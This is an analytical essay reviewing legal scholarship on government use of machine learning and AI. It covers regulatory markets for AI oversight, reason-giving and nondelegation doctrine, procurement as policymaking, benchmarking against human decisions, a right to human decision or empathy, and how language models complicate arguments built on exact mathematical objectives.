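In a regulatory market, the government would set the outcome and private regulators would work out how to achieve it. For self-driving cars, the government might set a limit on accident rates. Every manufacturer would have to hire one of several licensed regulators. That regulator might demand data from the cars and use machine learning to spot dangerous behaviour. Officials would track accidents among the cars each regulator oversees, and could suspend or revoke its licence if there were too many. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, but all would have to meet the public standard. Hadfield and Clark hope this competition would attract investment in better tools for overseeing AI, which they don't expect governments to build.

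Hadfield and Clark differ from Coglianese mainly over measurement. Their proposal requires the government to define an outcome clearly enough to test the private regulators against it, and Coglianese doubts that officials can usually do this. Self-driving cars are an easy case because crashes are simple to count. Hiring software is harder, since officials would first need to agree on what counts as fair. Hadfield and Clark would also allow broad principles, such as maintaining public confidence in road safety, but officials would probably struggle to revoke a licence on that basis without a long argument over whether the regulator had failed.

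Their criticism does expose a gap in his position, though. In his article, he treats the question of how safe is safe enough as a problem for performance standards, but management-based regulation doesn't answer it either. In practice, the firm decides first, and the regulator may or may not object.

Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that their own scheme could fail. A private regulator that depends on AI firms for business has a reason to go easy on them, and an industry with only two or three developers may be too small to support several competing regulators. Hadfield and Clark want governments to check results and make it easy for firms to switch regulators. Much of the work would therefore still fall to public officials, who would need considerable technical skill under either proposal.

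Coglianese suggests that regulators could use machine learning to help them oversee AI. An agency that did so would face the questions he and Lehr began with, since a firm it penalised based on an algorithm's output could ask a court whether the agency had given adequate reasons.

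## How legal scholars cite and dispute his conclusions

Scholars cite *Regulating by Robot* both as a source and to disagree with it, and a simple citation count doesn't separate the two. Bernard Bell, a law professor at Rutgers, cites the article in seven endnotes of *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?* (2021). Five use it as a source, for example on why machine learning is hard to explain, and the other two disagree with it. *The Automated Administrative State* cites it early on for the fact that federal agencies use algorithms, and then argues against the article.

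More recently, *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) listed it as one of three works on whether agencies' use of AI can satisfy doctrines such as nondelegation and due process. The citation does not endorse Coglianese's position. None of the three works adopts his conclusion that current law permits automated decisions.

### Patterns without reasons

Bell's main example is a hypothetical licensing rule for long-haul truck drivers. An algorithm finds that accidents correlate with drivers' credit scores, certain genetic markers and a family history of alcohol abuse, and the agency writes that pattern into a rule. Bell expects a court to strike the rule down as arbitrary unless the agency can show a causal link, or at least an intuitive one. He explicitly disagrees with Coglianese and Lehr on this point.

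He also objects that government should judge people by their conduct, and that such a rule would give a driver who wanted to keep a licence reason to work on his credit score instead of his driving. Public comment, he argues, would lose much of its value because critics would have to prove that the correlation was a coincidence or find the real cause themselves.

Coglianese addresses the same problem in *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (2021). The essay directly follows Bell's in the same issue of *Dædalus* but doesn't mention it, so it isn't a reply. He still thinks a general description of the algorithm is enough, provided the agency also shows that the algorithm meets its goal at least as well as the current process. He relies on a 1983 decision in which the Supreme Court told judges to be "most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. He also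 uses the thermometer example again, now with an official who uses one to fine a food processing company for storing food too warm.

Everyone already knows why temperature matters to food, but in Bell's example the algorithm chooses the criterion as well as measuring it. A validation test can show only that the criterion predicts accidents, not why. Bell seems right about general rules of this kind. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, though. Coglianese and Lehr also thought machine learning had limited use in rulemaking, partly because agencies need causal explanations there, and Bell cites them for that.

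Whether algorithms should decide individual cases is harder to settle. Bell relies on *Allentown Mack v. NLRB*, in which the Supreme Court faulted a labour agency for announcing one standard of proof and applying a stricter one. He argues that an algorithm does much the same because it forms its own standard and applies it out of sight. Coglianese and Lai answer the general complaint about opacity by pointing out that human judgment can be opaque too, and that the law doesn't require officials to explain their decisions completely. Both points are true, but people can at least ask an examiner which evidence mattered.

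Bell agrees with Coglianese and Lai that prediction is a poor way to establish what happened on a particular occasion. If a computer's screensaver is blue 90 percent of the time, Bell writes, that figure helps to predict its colour tomorrow, but a witness is better evidence of its colour last night. Coglianese and Lai similarly doubt that any dataset could show whether a defendant drove a red Corvette through a certain intersection on July 23. Prediction is better suited to decisions about disability benefits. The last step of the assessment is to decide whether someone of a given age, education and physical capacity could find work, which Bell regards as a prediction. The Social Security Administration already makes that decision using a grid dating from 1978.

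Bell's other stated disagreement with Coglianese is about race. He thinks a life-expectancy table that used race would be unconstitutional no matter how many other variables an algorithm added to it. Coglianese repeated his more permissive view in 2021, on the condition that equal protection doctrine did not change much. That condition is harder to take for granted since the Supreme Court's 2023 admissions decision.

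### Expertise

Calo and Citron argue that satisfying existing doctrine would not be enough. Courts let Congress hand power to agencies because Congress cannot master every technical field or keep up with changes in it, and agencies supposedly can. They argue that an agency gives up the qualities that justified its power when it turns its decisions over to software its staff neither understand nor control. They ask why Congress shouldn't then hire the software company directly.

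They criticize Coglianese and Lehr by name. They doubt that an objective function "bears the slightest resemblance to an intelligible principle" addressed to officials, and they say the two confuse the test for a lawful delegation with the reasons for allowing delegation at all.

Calo and Citron draw their evidence mostly from lawsuits. In the Arkansas home-care case, officials admitted that they didn't know how the system worked, and they had missed errors that the claimants' side found. Michigan reversed 64 percent of the determinations its unemployment-fraud software had produced. Calo and Citron concede that litigation presumably turns up the worst cases and that most of their examples involve states, not federal agencies. Several of the systems were crude, rule-based programs, so they are better evidence of careless automation than of problems with machine learning. In *The Automated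 State*, Engstrom (2024) complains that critics keep returning to Michigan's "decade-old MiDAS fiasco" and wants researchers to study a wider range of tools.

Coglianese doesn't cite Calo and Citron in his 2021 essay, but he makes nearly the opposite claim, that automation adds to an agency's expertise whenever it makes decisions more accurate. His example is the Veterans Administration, which adopted an algorithm to identify patients at high risk of suicide because it did better than experienced psychiatrists. Coglianese uses "expertise" to mean getting the right answer, while Calo and Citron also include understanding the answer and being able to change course when conditions change. An agency could easily get the right answer without that understanding or ability to adapt.

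Coglianese and Lai partly address this. They warn that an algorithm becomes "brittle" when the world changes faster than the agency can retrain it, as an economic forecasting model might in a pandemic, and they tell officials to be wary of contractors' sales pitches. But they also say contractors can supply some of the expertise an agency lacks; in Arkansas, however, the officials and their contractors blamed each other.

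Calo and Citron still want agencies to adopt technology where it strengthens their expertise and flexibility, and Coglianese's conditions would have ruled out the Arkansas system as it operated. In practice, much of their disagreement is about how often agencies will meet those conditions. The lawsuits give good reason to doubt that state agencies will, but rather less reason to doubt federal ones.

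### System design as policymaking

Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, trace the same ignorance to the way governments buy software. They argue that officials buy a machine-learning system like any other equipment, so nobody in government debates the policy choices inside it. They base this argument on general administrative law, and it was Calo and Citron who later contrasted their conclusion with Coglianese and Lehr's. In the Wisconsin sentencing case, the courts never established how the risk score took account of sex. Mulligan and Bamberger also cite a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who made open-records requests about six programs to 42 agencies in 23 states. Only one jurisdiction supplied both the algorithm and details of its development.

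A default setting can be a policy choice. Amazon's face-recognition software, which police departments used to identify suspects, reported a match at 80 percent confidence by default. At that setting, researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union found that it wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with people in a database of arrestees. Amazon's guide recommended 99 percent for many police uses. Mulligan and Bamberger think public officials should openly make the trade-off between false matches and missed ones.

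They use older cases to work out when such a choice needs a public process. In *Pickus v. United States Board of Parole* (1974), a federal appeals court held that the board should have taken public comment before adopting parole formulas, because the formulas narrowed its discretion in later cases. Turning a general standard into a number can itself be a policy decision. In *Hoctor v. Department of Agriculture*, another appeals court rejected an internal memorandum that required eight-foot fences around dangerous animals, where the regulation had required only "appropriate" ones.

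That reasoning could well apply to Coglianese's favourite example. His 2021 essay imagines software that awards disability benefits to claimants who meet "a specified probability threshold". If *Pickus* and *Hoctor* govern, the Social Security Administration would need to take public comment on where to set the threshold.

Coglianese would probably not object to public scrutiny of design choices, since he and Lai suggest opening key ones to advisory committees, peer reviewers and public comment. However, they say only that public notice will "often be appropriate" for high-stakes systems, partly to head off controversy, while Mulligan and Bamberger think the law already requires a reasoned, public record. Coglianese also sees an exact mathematical goal as a source of accountability, but Mulligan and Bamberger think the choice of goal is itself what needs public scrutiny. Their view is safer,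 because a vendor can write an exact goal that no official has examined.

### Tests against human decisions

In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, Engstrom and Ho are less hopeful about procedure. They find shortcomings in how the law now reviews agency action, both before and after it takes effect. They also reject the commonly offered remedies and propose prospective benchmarking instead. In a later essay, Engstrom lists what critics have asked for, including bans, licensing before use, publication of code and broad rights to challenge automated decisions.

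Coglianese supports a similar test. In an endnote to his 2021 essay, he suggests that before an agency abandons its human process, it could run the algorithm on randomly selected cases that people also decide in the usual way. Panels of experts could then examine the cases where the results differ. The panels are a useful addition because benchmarking alone doesn't show which decisions are better. He cites no source for the proposal in the endnote, although elsewhere in the essay he cites Engstrom and Ho's article for facts about enforcement tools.

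The proposals differ in timing. Coglianese and Lai want validation to continue into the early use of a system, "before any irreversible loss of human capital." Engstrom and Ho would have agencies keep reserving some cases for people to decide. Agencies would save less from automation, because they would have to keep examiners who can decide cases unaided, but they would also preserve some of the expertise that Calo and Citron fear losing.

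Engstrom has come to hold a view of the law close to Coglianese's. He expects courts to settle most disputes over government AI under existing law, and he wants scholars to work on adapting it. He writes that the law has never required anything near full transparency from government, which is almost the same point Coglianese made three years earlier. But Engstrom finds this less reassuring, because courts seldom review an agency's enforcement choices and individual appeals do little to fix errors that run through a whole system. A program may therefore survive because no court examines it properly.

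### A human decision or a human hearing

One response to all these problems is to insist that a person make the decision. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, examined that idea in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) and allowed that a well-calibrated machine may be better. Coglianese praises the article as an "excellent treatment" of the question and opposes such a right himself, because it would preserve all the flaws of human judgment for the sake of one virtue. He cites a 2011 study of the 15 most active judges in one Social Security office, whose approval rates ran from under 10 percent to over 90. (The agency sharply disputed parts of the study.)

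Coglianese wants to keep empathy in government as agencies automate decisions. The *Mathews* test for due process gives almost no weight to whether anyone listened. He says existing law will not do enough to protect empathy, and he proposes that courts define a "right to human empathy". When the stakes were high enough, an agency would have to offer people contact with an official as well as an automated decision. This is a change of emphasis from his earlier work with Lehr, which mostly asked whether existing law would allow automation.

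It is less clear what the official could do for the woman who has lost her disability benefits. Sympathy from someone with no power to help may only make things worse. Coglianese accepts in an endnote that officials should sometimes override the software out of mercy, but he worries that exceptions could become so common that they defeat the rule. He suggests having the system estimate its own confidence and letting officials step in only when its confidence is low. Bell, citing Huq, doubts that overrides improve on the algorithm's results. Coglianese's proposal would also not help people whose cases the software decided wrongly but with high confidence.

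### Language models

Coglianese's argument about delegation assumes, as he and Lai wrote, that someone must define a machine-learning system's goal mathematically, and that vague aims such as fairness or reasonableness would not do. Cuéllar and Huq (2022), in *Artificially Intelligent Regulation*, also saw a benefit in exact goals, because writing down what an algorithm should minimise forces government to state its goals and lets the public see the trade-offs. They added that legislators would have to rely on technologists to write these goals down, which could again give private interests influence.

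The large language models behind chatbots undermine that assumption. An agency can tell one in plain English to approve the disability claims that deserve approval, and it will produce answers. Its developers chose the mathematical objective it was trained on, which is to predict text and then to give responses that score well, and that objective has nothing to do with disability law. An agency can therefore automate a decision while leaving its own goal vague.

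Neither of Coglianese's two later essays considers this case, so its effect on his argument must be inferred. His argument from precedent probably still holds, since courts have accepted "public interest" as sufficient guidance for human officials, and a written instruction to a model can easily be more specific. His stronger claim, that automation makes delegated power more accountable, applies less well, because nothing now forces the agency to decide how many wrongful awards it will accept to avoid one wrongful denial. The model may in effect make that trade-off case by case, as examiners do today.

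The comparison with a thermometer also becomes weaker, since a thermometer doesn't have to interpret a statute. Coglianese answered the worry about private delegates by arguing that an algorithm pursues only the goals its operators define. That answer is weaker for a commercial model, because some of the model's goals come from the company that trained it.

An agency could recover part of what it had lost by publishing detailed instructions for comment and testing the model on past cases against error rates fixed in advance. The public would find the instructions easier to read than an objective function, but they would be a less reliable guide to what the system will do. A language model can also write out reasons for each decision, but this may not answer Bell, because those reasons may not reflect how the model reached its result. Mulligan and Bamberger point out that courts uphold an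 agency's action only on the reasons the agency relied on at the time.

In *Law and Empathy in the Automated State*, a chapter based on the 2021 essay, Coglianese uses the broader term "AI and ADM tools" (ADM is automated decision-making) where the essay referred to machine-learning algorithms. The new term includes language models, but the argument from mathematical precision does not apply to every tool the term covers.

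Caputo offers one approach that doesn't rely on the mathematics. Caputo considers using advanced AI to govern AI, for instance to set the thresholds at which a company must evaluate its systems for risks. People would give the AI guidance modelled on an "intelligible principle", require it to follow set procedures, and perhaps leave the final decision to an accountable human. Caputo calls the analysis preliminary, and it isn't about public benefits. Applied to them, it would rely mainly on procedure and human approval, though Coglianese and Lehr had argued that an agency could sometimes do without human approval.
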